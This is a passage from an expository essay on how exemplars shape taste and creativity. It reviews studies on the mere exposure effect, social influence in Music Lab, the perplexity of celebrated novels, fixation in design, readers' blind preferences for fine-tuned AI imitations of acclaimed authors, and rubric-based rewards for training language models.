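Celebrated works are also the ones people see most often. Psychologists have found that people tend to like something more after encountering it repeatedly, even if they don't remember the encounters. They call this the *mere exposure effect*. In 2003 the psychologist James Cutting tested whether the effect helps keep Impressionist paintings famous.

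Cutting used 66 pairs of images. One picture in each pair came from the collection of Gustave Caillebotte, a painter who bought his friends' work and left it to the French state. The other was a similar picture by the same artist from roughly the same years. Cutting and an assistant searched Cornell University's libraries for reproductions of the 132 pictures and found 4,232 reproductions in 980 books. Renoir's *Bal du Moulin de la Galette* appeared 282 times, and a few pictures appeared only twice.

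He then asked several groups of people which picture in each pair they liked better:

- 166 undergraduates chose the more frequently reproduced picture 59% of the time, although they reported recognizing fewer than 3% of the images.
- 19 faculty members and graduate students, who saw 25 of the pairs, chose it 57% of the time.
- Children aged six to nine, who saw 24 of the pairs, chose it 51% of the time, which is no different from chance.

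Among the undergraduates, the preference was stronger when the gap in reproductions was larger. The correlation was 0.54, so the gap accounted for about 29% of the variation in preference between pairs. Caillebotte's pictures had no advantage over their matches.

Adults may also prefer some pictures because they see that they are better, and publishers may reproduce those pictures for the same reason. The comparison with children can't rule this out, because children differ from adults in more than exposure. The children's choices were consistent with one another and seemed to favor bright colors, so they may have used a different standard.

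Cutting's final experiment is better evidence because he controlled some of the exposure himself. Over 21 meetings of a psychology class, he showed the less famous picture of each pair four times and the more famous one once, for about two seconds each and without comment. At the next meeting, the students chose the more famous picture 48% of the time. Students in the first study had chosen it 57% of the time for the same 51 pairs, so the merits of the paintings don't explain the difference.

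The two groups were classes from different years rather than random halves of one class, which weakens the comparison. Even if exposure caused the whole nine-point shift, it may not have caused the original lead. Repeated exposure could make people like a picture more even if the picture first became famous for its quality.

### Kinkade, Millais and bad art

All of Cutting's pictures were by admired artists, so he couldn't find out whether exposure also helps bad art. *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, by Meskin, Moore and colleagues, describes an experiment designed to test this. It used landscapes by the respected Victorian painter John Everett Millais and by Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work one critic called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". More than 100 students took part, according to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like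 it*. One group saw some of the paintings once and others four or five times during their classes. A control group saw none of the paintings before both groups rated them all.

*The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment*, a philosophical paper that is critical of the experiment, gives the average ratings on a 10-point scale:

| Painter | Control group | Group with earlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Kinkade (48 paintings) | 5.8 | 4.92 |
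| Millais (12 paintings) | 5.22 | 5.67 |

Meskin and colleagues concluded that the effect of exposure depends on artistic value. The averages fit that conclusion, but neither the rise in ratings for Millais nor the difference in how exposure affected the two painters' ratings was statistically significant. For both painters, students in the exposed group gave lower ratings to the paintings they had seen most often, though the difference was not significant for Millais.

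*The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* also objects that the control group preferred the supposedly bad paintings. This seems less damaging. If repeated looking helps people notice faults, first impressions should favor Kinkade more than later ones do, and the order of the two averages did reverse after exposure.

But the reversal may have other causes. Four-fifths of the paintings were by Kinkade, so students may have grown tired of his style. More participants had also heard of Millais than of Kinkade, according to Hyperallergic's *Bad Art Definitely Bad, Science Confirms* (2013).

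Meskin and colleagues considered using paintings by Armen Eloyan, whose work a critic had associated with deliberate badness, in follow-up experiments, but dropped the idea because they came to like the paintings. They reasoned that repeated viewing should have made bad paintings less appealing. Selecting bad art by this rule would assume the conclusion, because any painting that became more appealing with exposure would no longer count as bad.

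In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, Cutting replies that one bad artist can't represent all bad art. He says a proper test would need at least two good artists and two bad ones from the same period, with similar results within each category. His own pairs held artist, period and subject roughly constant. He is willing to accept that exposure might work differently for good and bad art. He doesn't deny that quality matters, but he left it out of his account because he had no idea how to measure it.

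Cutting's design is more convincing than that of the Leeds experiment, although it answers a narrower question. It provides good evidence that exposure can change which of two respectable paintings people prefer. The Leeds experiment tested whether quality limits this effect, but because it compared only Kinkade with Millais, it can't separate quality from the other differences between them.

Cutting's students preferred the familiar pictures without recognizing most of them, and preference was unrelated to recognition across pairs. Excluding readers who recognize a passage may therefore not be enough to remove the exposure effect from a blind test of exemplars.

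The effect may also extend to imitations. The philosopher Bence Nanay objected that Cutting had shown only that people come to like particular pictures, not whole styles. In reply, Cutting cited an experiment with Chinese characters and polygons in which exposure had the largest effect on the exact items people had seen and a smaller effect on new items of the same type. If literary style works similarly, readers who grew up with Austen may slightly prefer a new text that sounds like her, even when they don't know why. However, the experiment did not test prose, and Cutting had not tested the idea with paintings, though he called doing so "a good idea".

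### Giving the same songs several histories

Cutting claims only that exposure helps to maintain a canon. He thinks early purchases by collectors, museum bequests and publicity matter more at the start. Nobody can rerun the history of Impressionism to see whether other paintings would have become famous, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran a similar experiment with pop songs in *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market*.

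On a website called Music Lab, 14,341 participants could listen to songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they wanted. Some participants saw nothing about other people's choices. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same 48 songs and no downloads. A second experiment strengthened the influence of earlier choices by listing the songs in order of popularity.

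Salganik and colleagues measured how unequally downloads were distributed with the *Gini coefficient*. This is the sum of the differences in downloads between all pairs of songs, scaled so that 0 means every song is equally popular and values near 1 mean one song has almost all the downloads. For example, if four songs share 100 downloads, a 40–30–20–10 split has a Gini coefficient of 0.25, and an 85–5–5–5 split has one of 0.60.

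In both experiments, the songs' success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without social information. It also varied more from one world to another than it did when people chose independently. Both effects were larger when the songs appeared in order of popularity.

Chance can make one of two equally good songs far more popular than the other. Suppose each song starts with one download, and each new visitor chooses a song with a probability equal to its current share of downloads. After many visitors, every split between the songs is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one song will have at least 90% of the downloads because of an early lead it gained by luck. If 1,000 visitors instead chose at random without seeing the counts, each song's share would be between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time.

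Participants in Music Lab could hear the songs, so quality had more influence than it does in this model. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its success in the independent group. By this measure, better songs did better on average. The best songs rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

*The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* concludes that listeners can recognize a bad song but can't reliably distinguish the great from the merely good. The experiment doesn't quite support that. It shows that a song's place in one chart is an unreliable guide to what listeners would choose independently, and those independent choices measure only popularity with participants recruited mostly from a website for teenagers. A panel of musicians might have ranked the songs differently.

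### What luck does to the criteria

If chance alone decides which of several good songs becomes a hit, the mistakes aren't biased toward any particular feature. A large collection of hits from many separate worlds can still produce sound criteria, as with the imaginary books.

An irrelevant feature is much more likely to seem characteristic of hits when the collection is small. Suppose an editor studies only five hits, and 40% of all songs have some irrelevant feature, such as a slow introduction. The chance that at least four of the five hits have it is about 9%. If the editor checks 50 features like this one, four or five will probably seem characteristic of hits. With 50 independent hits, the chance that at least 80% share any one of these features is practically zero.

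Social influence is a bigger problem if the first visitors share a taste. If they happen to like slow introductions, their downloads push such songs up the chart, where later visitors are more likely to try them. Slow introductions then become common among the hits, largely regardless of what later visitors would have chosen by themselves. The errors now favor one kind of song, and collecting more hits from the same world won't remove them. Literary history is a single world, in which reviewers, publishers and teachers have all been able to see one another's choices.

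### Celebrated novels are harder to predict

The evidence so far suggests that celebrated works share some conventional features but tend to be less predictable than other works. Learning from them may therefore not necessarily reward conformity.

*Good Books are Complex Matters* measured the perplexity of its 9,089 novels with versions of GPT-2, an early language model. Canonical novels and novels by Nobel laureates had the highest perplexity. Bestsellers and books with high ratings on Goodreads had below-average perplexity. The canonical and Nobel novels also had harder sentences and vocabulary, and their emotional ups and downs followed a less regular pattern.

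The paper trained classifiers to separate each celebrated group from the other novels, then removed sets of features to see how much each one mattered. It reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalize both missed cases and false alarms:

| Group | All features | Without perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| By Nobel laureates | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Longlisted for major prizes | 0.70 | 0.63 |

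Perplexity helped in every case, though the drop for the Nobel group is only slightly larger than the usual variation between runs. The scores may also be too high, because some of the classifier's success could come from recognizing individual authors' styles. The 85 Nobel novels come from just 18 authors, and the paper describes no precaution like Underwood and Sellers's against testing the classifier on authors it had already seen.

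The canonical label was also assigned by author, so it covers every novel in the collection by an author in the Norton anthologies, including minor ones. The result is therefore about how celebrated authors write and may not explain why their best-known books succeeded.

GPT-2 was trained on web pages, where famous novels are quoted and discussed more than obscure ones. This may have biased the test, probably against the finding, because it should make famous novels easier for GPT-2 to predict, yet they were harder. However, web pages aren't a good sample of what people were writing in 1890 or 1950, so a novel's high perplexity shows that it differs from GPT-2's training text, not necessarily from other novels of its time.

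### Surprising research papers

In *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, Zhang and Evans (2025) came closer to measuring how much a research paper departs from its contemporaries. They analyzed more than two million papers published just after the training data of five language models ended, so the models had learned from earlier research but couldn't have memorized the new papers. They calculated the perplexity of each abstract and compared it with the paper's reception.

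Among 8,005 conference papers with public reviews, award winners had higher perplexity than the rest in every model tested. Average ratings also rose with perplexity, but the correlation was as low as 0.03, which would account for only about a thousandth of the variation in ratings. The relationship was clearer for the highest ratings, where the odds of being in the top 5% were at least 1.69 times as large for each one-unit rise in the logarithm of perplexity.

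Reviewers were also less sure about surprising papers, using words such as "perhaps" and "might" more often for papers in the top fifth for perplexity than for those in the bottom fifth. Across the wider collection, Zhang and Evans found that the most surprising papers were overrepresented among both the most celebrated and the most discounted work. A prize committee sees mainly the successes, so a rubric based on prizewinning papers would understate the risk that a surprising paper will be discounted.

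Unusual phrasing doesn't seem to explain the results. When Zhang and Evans replaced more and more of the words in an abstract with synonyms, its perplexity stayed within half a standard deviation of the original. The test would make less sense for a novel, because readers admire a novel partly for the author's choice between synonyms.

Not every field rewards surprise. Zhang and Evans found that the least surprising humanities research was the most celebrated and cited. This doesn't contradict the finding about novels, since scholarship about literature isn't literature, but it does mean we can't assume that a field rewards surprise because another does.

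### How a departure turns into a convention

Even if admired works often depart from what surrounds them, criteria drawn from those works may not encourage new departures. Whether a work is a departure depends on its contemporaries, but a criterion such as "closes on an image" describes the work alone, so it stays the same when the contemporaries change.

Suppose that only one story in 20 ends on an image when an admired writer starts doing it. Part of the ending's effect may come from being unusual. Other writers copy it, teachers recommend it, and eventually half of all stories end that way. A new story with such an ending still gets full marks under the rubric, although the ending is no longer unusual.

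The poetry study found a real change of this sort. Words that were common in reviewed volumes gradually became more common in all volumes, including obscure ones. As a result, a model trained on poetry from 1845 to 1869 gave volumes from the 1870s a higher chance of review than it gave the volumes it had learned from. The actual proportion of reviewed volumes was the same in both periods, because Underwood and Sellers had spread the reviewed and obscure volumes evenly over the century. Poems had to become darker and more concrete to stand out, so anyone who kept using the old model with a fixed passing score would have accepted a growing share of ordinary poetry.

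Underwood and Sellers don't claim to know why this happened. They suggest that poets may have imitated the standards implicit in prominent examples and slightly exaggerated them. It could also be that readers defined good poetry by contrasting the latest work with an embarrassing past, so that the general trend created the standard. Both explanations could be true. If imitation was part of the cause, nineteenth-century poets exaggerated whatever distinguished the exemplars, as a model does when it is post-trained with a weak penalty.

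Departures can also disappear from the criteria because they go in different directions. Suppose ordinary novels of a period average 20 words per sentence, while five of ten admired novels average 8 and the other five average 32. All ten are unusual, but their overall average is still 20, so a scorer that gives sentence length a single positive or negative weight will learn nothing from it. An editor listing what most of the ten have in common won't mention sentence length either. The criteria will keep only the features the admired novels share, which may be their least distinctive ones.

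A more flexible scorer could learn to reward both very short and very long sentences, but it would still give no credit to a writer who departed from convention in some other way.

Developers could try to reward a new work's departure from recent ones by comparing them, much as Zhang and Evans did with models trained on earlier research. This would keep the standard up to date, but it would also reward what Kant called "original nonsense."

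## Experiments with people who imitate and people who judge imitations

Underwood and Sellers could only suggest that imitation made nineteenth-century poetry darker, because they couldn't see what other poets would have written without the admired poems. Psychologists can test for a similar effect on a small scale by showing examples to only some people, asking everyone for something new, and comparing the results.

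### Copying without meaning to

In *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) asked 94 psychology students to invent creatures for an imaginary planet like Earth. They had 20 minutes to draw as many new and different creatures as they could, and another 20 minutes to do the same for toys. Before each task, about half of them looked at three examples for 90 seconds. The example creatures all had four legs, two antennae and a tail.

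Students in both groups drew about three creatures each. In the group that saw the examples, an average of 37% of a student's creatures had tails, compared with 15% in the other group. For antennae, the figures were 17% and 5%. Four legs were only slightly more common, and that difference could be due to chance. The toys showed the same pattern. In a second experiment, a 23-minute gap between the examples and the drawing didn't significantly weaken the effect.

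Perhaps the students thought they were supposed to follow the examples. To find out, Smith and colleagues gave four groups of 20 students different instructions and measured how often the three features appeared in their creatures:

| What the students saw and heard | Average frequency of the three features |
|---|---|
| No examples | 16% |
| Examples only | 25% |
| Examples, with a request to be as different from them as possible | 33% |
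| Examples described as some of the best ideas so far, with a request for similar ones | 44% |

The students in the third row had also heard that such examples restrict people's creativity. They still used the features significantly more often than students who saw no examples. The difference between 25% and 33% could be due to chance, so the warning may not have backfired, but it is unlikely to have helped much. Smith and colleagues conclude that the students copied unintentionally, because the examples were fresh in their memory.

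The fourth group's situation is most like a classroom, because someone in authority presented the examples as good work. Students in this group also copied the most, although they were told not to copy any idea exactly.

Smith and colleagues also summarize an earlier study by Jansson and Smith (1991), in which engineering students and professional designers worked on practical problems such as a spill-proof disposable cup. People who saw an example were more likely to use its features, even when those features were unsuitable or the instructions ruled them out. Their designs also tended to share the example's omissions, such as the lack of an overflow device in a measuring cup for blind people.

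This is close to Kant's worry about pupils who copy a master's deformities, because a missing overflow device is a real defect. The creature experiments provide less evidence about quality, because nobody judged whether the creatures with tails were worse, and the shared features were chosen arbitrarily. The researchers treat copying as a drawback because the task called for novelty, but they accept that building on experience is often useful.

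*How examples may (and may not) constrain creativity* (1996) confirmed the effect in three more experiments, in which people again took up features of the examples. *Conceptual priming in a generative problem-solving task* (Marsh, Bink and Hicks, 1999) used examples whose shared features all related to hostility. Participants gave their own creations hostile features that none of the examples had. They had apparently picked up the theme, so a checklist of copied features would have missed some of the influence.

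### When examples make work more original

Copying features doesn't necessarily make the whole work less original. *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined the results of 43 design studies. Compared with people who saw no examples, those who saw some produced more ideas related to the examples and covered fewer categories of ideas, but their ideas were more novel.

One possible explanation is that designers who stick to one kind of bicycle rack get past its obvious versions. Whatever the reason, originality and variety can move in opposite directions, and researchers have reported a similar pattern among writers who use AI. The average also hides a lot of disagreement between results. *Inspiration and fixation*, a review of 25 experiments with broadly similar designs, found great variety in their methods and results.

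Ishibashi and Okada's *How Copying Artwork Affects Students' Artistic Creativity* describes a Japanese experiment that found a clear benefit from copying. Thirty undergraduates with little art training drew pictures over three days. On the first day, everyone made original drawings of things like a pinecone and a cocktail glass. On the second day, two groups of ten copied abstract drawings by a modern Japanese artist and tried to imagine the artist's intentions, while a control group continued with its own drawings. On the last day, one copying group drew in the artist's style, while the other copying group and the control group made another original drawing.

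Two professional artists rated the original drawings without knowing which group had made them. They used 17 items that covered attractiveness, originality and technique. Ratings rose more between the first and last days for students who had copied than for the control group.

The students who had copied and then drawn freely didn't simply reproduce the artist's manner. *The role of inspiration in artistic creation* (Okada, 2016) reports that their drawings averaged 3.3 on a 7-point scale of similarity to the artist's work, against 5.9 for the group that was trying to imitate it. Their habit of drawing realistically changed most. Their share of realistic pictures fell from 70% to 20%, while the control group's rose from 80% to 90%. Half of the control group, but none of the students who had copied, said they couldn't think of anything new and had just sketched what they saw.

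In two follow-up experiments, copying unfamiliar abstract or semi-abstract art raised creativity ratings, but copying realistic art didn't. Looking at the unfamiliar art for long enough raised ratings as much as copying it did, but a verbal suggestion had no effect.

The first experiment's groups were small, and its judges were modern artists. The students had copied a modern artist's abstract drawings and moved away from realism, perhaps toward what the judges already liked. A panel of portrait painters might have preferred the control group's careful sketches. More than half of the 17 items concerned originality, and ratings on all the items tended to rise and fall together, so the total score can't show whether the drawings improved in any way other than becoming less conventional.

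Even so, the results are compatible with those of Smith and colleagues. The American students glanced at three creatures with familiar body parts and borrowed some of the parts, whereas the Japanese students spent a whole session with drawings that broke a rule they had been following without noticing. People who see no examples still have habits, which they probably learned from earlier examples. An example may therefore free people from convention if it is unfamiliar and they study it closely, but reinforce convention if it resembles what they already know.

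Experience may also matter. Okada followed Takeshi Shinohara, an artist with more than 30 years of experience, as he responded to a replica of Marcel Duchamp's *Large Glass*. Shinohara made over 100 drawings and photographs in a few weeks, then developed his own concept, "white noise", which led to works quite unlike Duchamp's. Okada suggests that an artist who still depended on external criteria might only have altered parts of the *Large Glass*. This is a single case with no comparison artist, but it illustrates well what Kant meant by following a model without imitating it.

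### Exemplars in teaching

Teachers have long disagreed about imitation. Imitation was central to classical training in rhetoric, according to a history of the subject cited in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026). Many art educators believe that copying damages creativity, especially in children. Ishibashi and Okada suspect that schools can teach a narrow standard even without asking students to copy a master. Japanese pupils spend most of their art classes sketching, which may teach them that drawings are meant to record how things look.

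The standards that teachers pass on also change. Chakrabarty and Dhillon draw on the critic Mark McGurl's history of American creative writing programs, in which "show, don't tell" was a slogan of the 1940s and 1950s. "Find your voice," which McGurl considers effectively the opposite advice, replaced it in the 1960s and 1970s. A rubric that rewards showing may therefore preserve one period's taste in teaching, although the experiment with "show" and "tell" sentences suggests this taste had some basis in what readers enjoy.

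Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 writers, nearly all of them students or recent graduates of Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing. Some thought their own training made writers sound alike. One said that students arrive having read "the same canon". Another saw no difference between "the homogenizing voice of AI" and the influence of American MFA programs. A third thought that programs would now have to favor students with exceptional styles, because AI is so good at established ones.

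These opinions come from people who know the programs well, but they don't measure the programs' effects. Students with similar tastes may choose to apply, and admissions committees may choose applicants who write alike. To measure the effects, researchers would have to compare graduates' stories with stories by similar writers who were never admitted, and with what the graduates wrote before they enrolled.

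### Fifty authors and their imitators

The interviews followed an experiment that measured the faithfulness and writing quality of imitations separately. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 trained writers and several language models imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie.

For each author, three of the writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of another passage by that author. They then wrote up to 450 words with the same content as that passage, in the author's style. The writers could choose whom to imitate, earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit. Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions.

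The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into short passages and had a model summarize each passage. Each copy learned to turn the summaries back into its author's prose. The researchers left out of the training data the passage that the writers and models would later imitate.

Readers then compared a human excerpt with a model's excerpt without knowing where either came from. To judge quality, they saw only the two excerpts and chose the better written one. To judge stylistic fidelity, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in style and voice. The readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

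Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose readers choose the model's excerpt in 74 of 100 comparisons:

- The model's odds of winning are 74/26, or about 2.85.
- The human writer's odds of winning are 26/74, or about 0.35.
- The odds ratio is 2.85/0.35, or about 8.1.

A ratio of 1 means that readers had no preference, and a ratio below 1 means that they preferred the human excerpt. Because the human's odds are the reciprocal of the model's, the ratio is the square of the model's odds and can make a preference seem stronger than it was. For example, a ratio of 8 means that readers chose the model slightly less than three times as often as the human.

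The percentages in this table show how often readers chose the model's excerpt, which follows from each odds ratio:

| Readers and type of model | Closer in style | Better written |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, prompted models | 0.16 (29%) | 0.13 (27%) |
| General readers, prompted models | 1.06 (51%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Experts, fine-tuned models | 8.16 (74%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, fine-tuned models | 16.65 (80%) | 5.42 (70%) |

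The experts strongly preferred human writing to that of the prompted models, but they preferred the fine-tuned models' writing to human writing on both quality and style. Their preference on quality was modest, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 1.16 to 3.02, which corresponds to choosing the model 52% to 63% of the time. General readers preferred the quality of the prompted models' writing to that of human writing but saw no difference in style. Fine-tuning increased their preference for the models.

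Chakrabarty and Dhillon count majority votes instead of individual choices, which makes the reversal look sharper. Most of the three experts judging each pair preferred the human excerpt on quality in 82.7% of pairs with prompted models, but preferred the model's excerpt in 62.2% of pairs after fine-tuning.

### How much the readers agreed

The experts agreed with one another far more than the general readers did, as measured by *kappa*, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. For quality, the experts' kappa was 0.41 with prompted models and 0.67 with fine-tuned ones, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 for the general readers.

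One general reader's choice, like a single Goodreads rating, is a poor predictor of what the next reader will think, but on average, hundreds of readers clearly preferred the models' writing. A reward model trained on enough of these choices would probably give higher scores to the prompted models' style, which the experts disliked.

The readers' written explanations help show why the groups differed. General readers often praised writing that "flows well" or is easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations and paid more attention to the narrator's perspective, imagery and sentence structure. Two experts who compared the same imitations of the memoirist Cheryl Strayed both singled out a comparison to an "enamel-blue tulip-shaped pot".

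General readers sometimes objected to the trait that made an imitation faithful. One reader of an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for very long sentences, asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long". If that reader voted accordingly, the excerpt lost on quality because of a trait that should have helped it on fidelity.

### What clichés explain

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that fine-tuning changed the experts' minds by removing the features that make AI prose recognizable, especially clichés. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, the higher Pangram's confidence score that a text came from a model, the less the experts liked it, but general readers showed no such aversion.

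The researchers measured clichés by asking a language model to list possible ones in each excerpt. Two of the researchers then separately reviewed the list, and only the phrases they both considered clichés were kept. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between detectability and the experts' preferences in the prompted excerpts. After fine-tuning, it accounted for 1.3%, indistinguishable from zero.

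Clichés therefore explain a small part of the link. Even together with two other stylistic features, they account for only about a quarter of it in the prompted excerpts, so the experts were mostly reacting to something else. The low figure after fine-tuning is hard to interpret because the detector flagged so few of those excerpts that there was little left to explain.

As Sibley's argument would suggest, a rubric that penalized clichés would have caught one of the prompted models' faults, but it would not have shown the models how to write like Marilynne Robinson.

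### Fidelity as a measure of quality

Prose can closely imitate celebrated authors and still be good. In blind comparisons, expert readers chose the fine-tuned model's excerpts more often than those by trained writers for 29 of the 30 authors when judging style, and for 28 when judging quality.

It is less clear that resemblance caused the improvement. Fine-tuning made the models sound more like particular authors, but it also made them sound less like AI assistants, and the experts could have liked either change. An experiment could separate the two by fine-tuning a model on competent, little-known books. If experts preferred its prose for quality just as often, the improvement would come from sounding less like an assistant and wouldn't depend on training on celebrated works.

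Some of the improvement may also come from editing. The researchers had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned models' excerpts, and they mention no similar help for the human writers. The editing could have affected the quality judgments in particular, because the instructions listed coherence, fluency and effectiveness as things for readers to consider, but didn't include originality.

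Fidelity rose more than quality did. Among experts, the models' win rate rose from 29% to 74% on fidelity and from 27% to 58% on quality. Using fidelity to predict quality would have overestimated the fine-tuned models' win rate on quality by 16 percentage points.

These figures compare prompted models imitating 50 authors with fine-tuned models imitating 30. Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared the two conditions on the same 30 authors, pooling all readers' votes. For the median author, fine-tuning raised the model's share of wins by 34.2 percentage points for fidelity and 13.4 points for quality. Most of these votes came from general readers.

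Fidelity improved for 29 of the 30 authors, while quality improved for 24. So for at least five authors, readers found the model's imitation more faithful but its writing no better. Some of these cases may be due to chance, since there was only one fine-tuned excerpt per author.

The correlation between the experts' judgments of fidelity and quality also fell, from 0.64 with prompted models to 0.39 with fine-tuned ones. General readers' correlation fell less, from 0.52 to 0.45. Chakrabarty and colleagues think that signs of AI had been lowering the experts' opinion of both fidelity and quality, and that experts could judge the two separately once those signs were gone.

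A fidelity score that correlates at 0.64 with experts' opinions of a model's early drafts could therefore seem like a useful reward, but become much less useful after training removes the obvious faults. But the experiment didn't train a model on such a score, and an LLM judge might weigh fidelity differently from human readers.

Imitation can require little text, which is another reason to be careful. The researchers fine-tuned one model on only two books by Tony Tulathimutte and another on 22 by Haruki Murakami, and across all 30 authors they found no relationship between the amount of training text and the model's success. An author's manner may be fairly easy to learn from a few examples, but this tells us little about whether a model can learn what made the books worth writing.

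### What 450 words leave out

The summaries gave every writer and model the events, the characters and often the central ideas of a passage by an acclaimed author. Imitators of Ottessa Moshfegh, for example, had to find words for a scene she had already invented, in which the narrator watches a recording of a woman leaping from one of the Twin Towers and is struck by her beauty and courage.

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a short excerpt isolates the voice an author has to sustain in a longer work, and that writing one takes more than pastiche. Their argument is reasonable for sentence-level style, but readers can't tell from 450 words whether a plot holds together or whether a voice becomes tiresome after 200 pages.

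The comparison with human writers is also narrow. The writers were imitating someone else from 20 short samples, while each fine-tuned model had learned from an author's complete works. Nobody compared the imitations with the originals, because readers might have recognized the originals or found them online. Nobody compared them with stories the writers had made up and told in their own voices, either. So the experiment shows that readers preferred a model's imitations to trained writers' imitations, but not that they would prefer them to those writers' best work. The poor results for prompting may not apply to newer models.

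### The experts look back at their choices

A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty and Dhillon showed 15 pairs of excerpts to each of the 21 writers they interviewed. In ten pairs, another expert had preferred a model's excerpt to the writer's own. In the other five, the writer had preferred a model's excerpt to a colleague's.

Many were upset. One had been sure they could recognize AI writing and was "pretty horrified". Another admitted that the model wrote competently, at least line by line, and was sometimes funny. Several began to doubt their ability to judge writing, and some came to locate the value of literature in the experience and thought behind a text instead of in the text itself.

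Knowing who wrote a text may have affected these second thoughts, as attribution bias would predict. One writer admitted that "you want to always be picking the person". The selection of pairs also made the models look stronger than they were, because each writer saw only pairs that a model had won. The experts had preferred human writing in most of the comparisons with prompted models.

Still, some of the writers raised doubts that apply no matter who wrote the excerpts. One looked mainly for readability and worried about having chosen "the easier as opposed to the more unique". Blind reading can't prevent this, because it hides the author's name but doesn't change what the reader has learned to look for. Another writer reasoned that a model trained on an author's work would naturally reproduce the patterns of grammar and structure "that I then praised".

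Blind expert preference is one of the best available proxies for quality, but these experts had similar training and, by one writer's account, had read much the same books. Their high agreement about the fine-tuned excerpts may partly reflect that shared education. Critics who learned to read in another language or tradition, or who mostly read genre fiction, could judge the same 90 pairs. If they also preferred the fine-tuned excerpts, the result would be harder to attribute to the taste of American writing programs.

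## Reward systems built from exemplary writing

The fine-tuned models in that experiment learned directly from an author's books. Many other systems use exemplars to build a scorer, which is then used to train the model. A good scorer could reward the exemplars' merits and ignore their accidental features. So far this seems easier in medicine than in fiction, and it depends heavily on which texts the developers compared to build the scorer.

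### From a reference answer to a reward

Gunjal and colleagues built rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and as many scientific ones. The model that wrote the criteria from the reference answers also gave each one a label. The researchers converted the labels into weights:

- Essential: 1.0
- Important: 0.7
- Optional: 0.3
- Pitfall: 0.9

A pitfall is a likely mistake, and an answer earns the points by avoiding it.

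During training, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. In one version, the judge checked each criterion separately, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met. In another, which generally worked better, the judge read the whole rubric and gave each answer a single score from 1 to 10.

Training then made answers more likely if their rewards were above the average for the same question, and less likely if they were below it. This method, called *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), prevents every answer to an easy question from looking good. The other training experiments below use GRPO or a close variant.

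For one comparison, Gunjal and colleagues used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring rubrics by physicians. They trained models on 3,500 of the conversations and tested them on 1,000 others:

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's mark, with no reference or rubric | 23.9% |
| A judge's mark for each answer compared with the reference | 31.7% |
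| A rubric that a model wrote without the reference | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from the reference | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Criteria drawn from an exemplar worked better than comparing answers with the exemplar directly, and much better than imitating it. This suggests turning an exemplar into criteria can filter out some of its irrelevant features. But HealthBench itself grades with rubrics, which probably favors models trained on them. The advantage over direct comparison was small in the main experiments, which also used multiple-choice science questions.

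Using the same generic criteria for every question did worse than using criteria written for each question. This is discouraging for fiction, where most rubrics are generic.

### Comparing strong answers with each other

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Chasing the Tail* that a scorer's mistakes matter most at the top of the scale. In the formula for the optimum, training multiplies a text's probability by e^(reward/b). Suppose a model's texts have rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, and b is 0.1. After training, about 63% of its output will come from the former top tenth, and less than 1% from the former bottom half. A scorer therefore does far more harm by confusing excellent texts with flashy ones, which spoils most of the output, than by confusing bad texts with terrible ones.

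A simple rubric often can't separate the best answers. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote two answers that diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind a girl's eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the answers and the rubric and asked it to improve the criteria. One new criterion required a mention of urgent imaging, which only one answer included. Under the revised rubric, the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

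The full method repeats this step. It scores all the candidate answers, takes the top two, asks GPT-4.1 what distinguishes them, and revises the rubric. Better candidates produced better rubrics, as these results for medicine show:

| Answers used to refine the rubric | Wins against a stronger model | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
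| One pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four pairs of excellent answers | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four pairs of excellent answers from varied models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

This gives the editor with fifty prize-winning stories another kind of contrast set, drawn from the exemplars themselves. Comparing two prizewinners would never suggest the past tense as a criterion if both used it, but it could still suggest ornate prose if only one was ornate. The instructions to GPT-4.1 also don't identify the better answer, so whether each new criterion rewards or penalizes a trait depends on GPT-4.1's own judgment. GPT-4.1 decided the wins too, so HealthBench is the more independent test.

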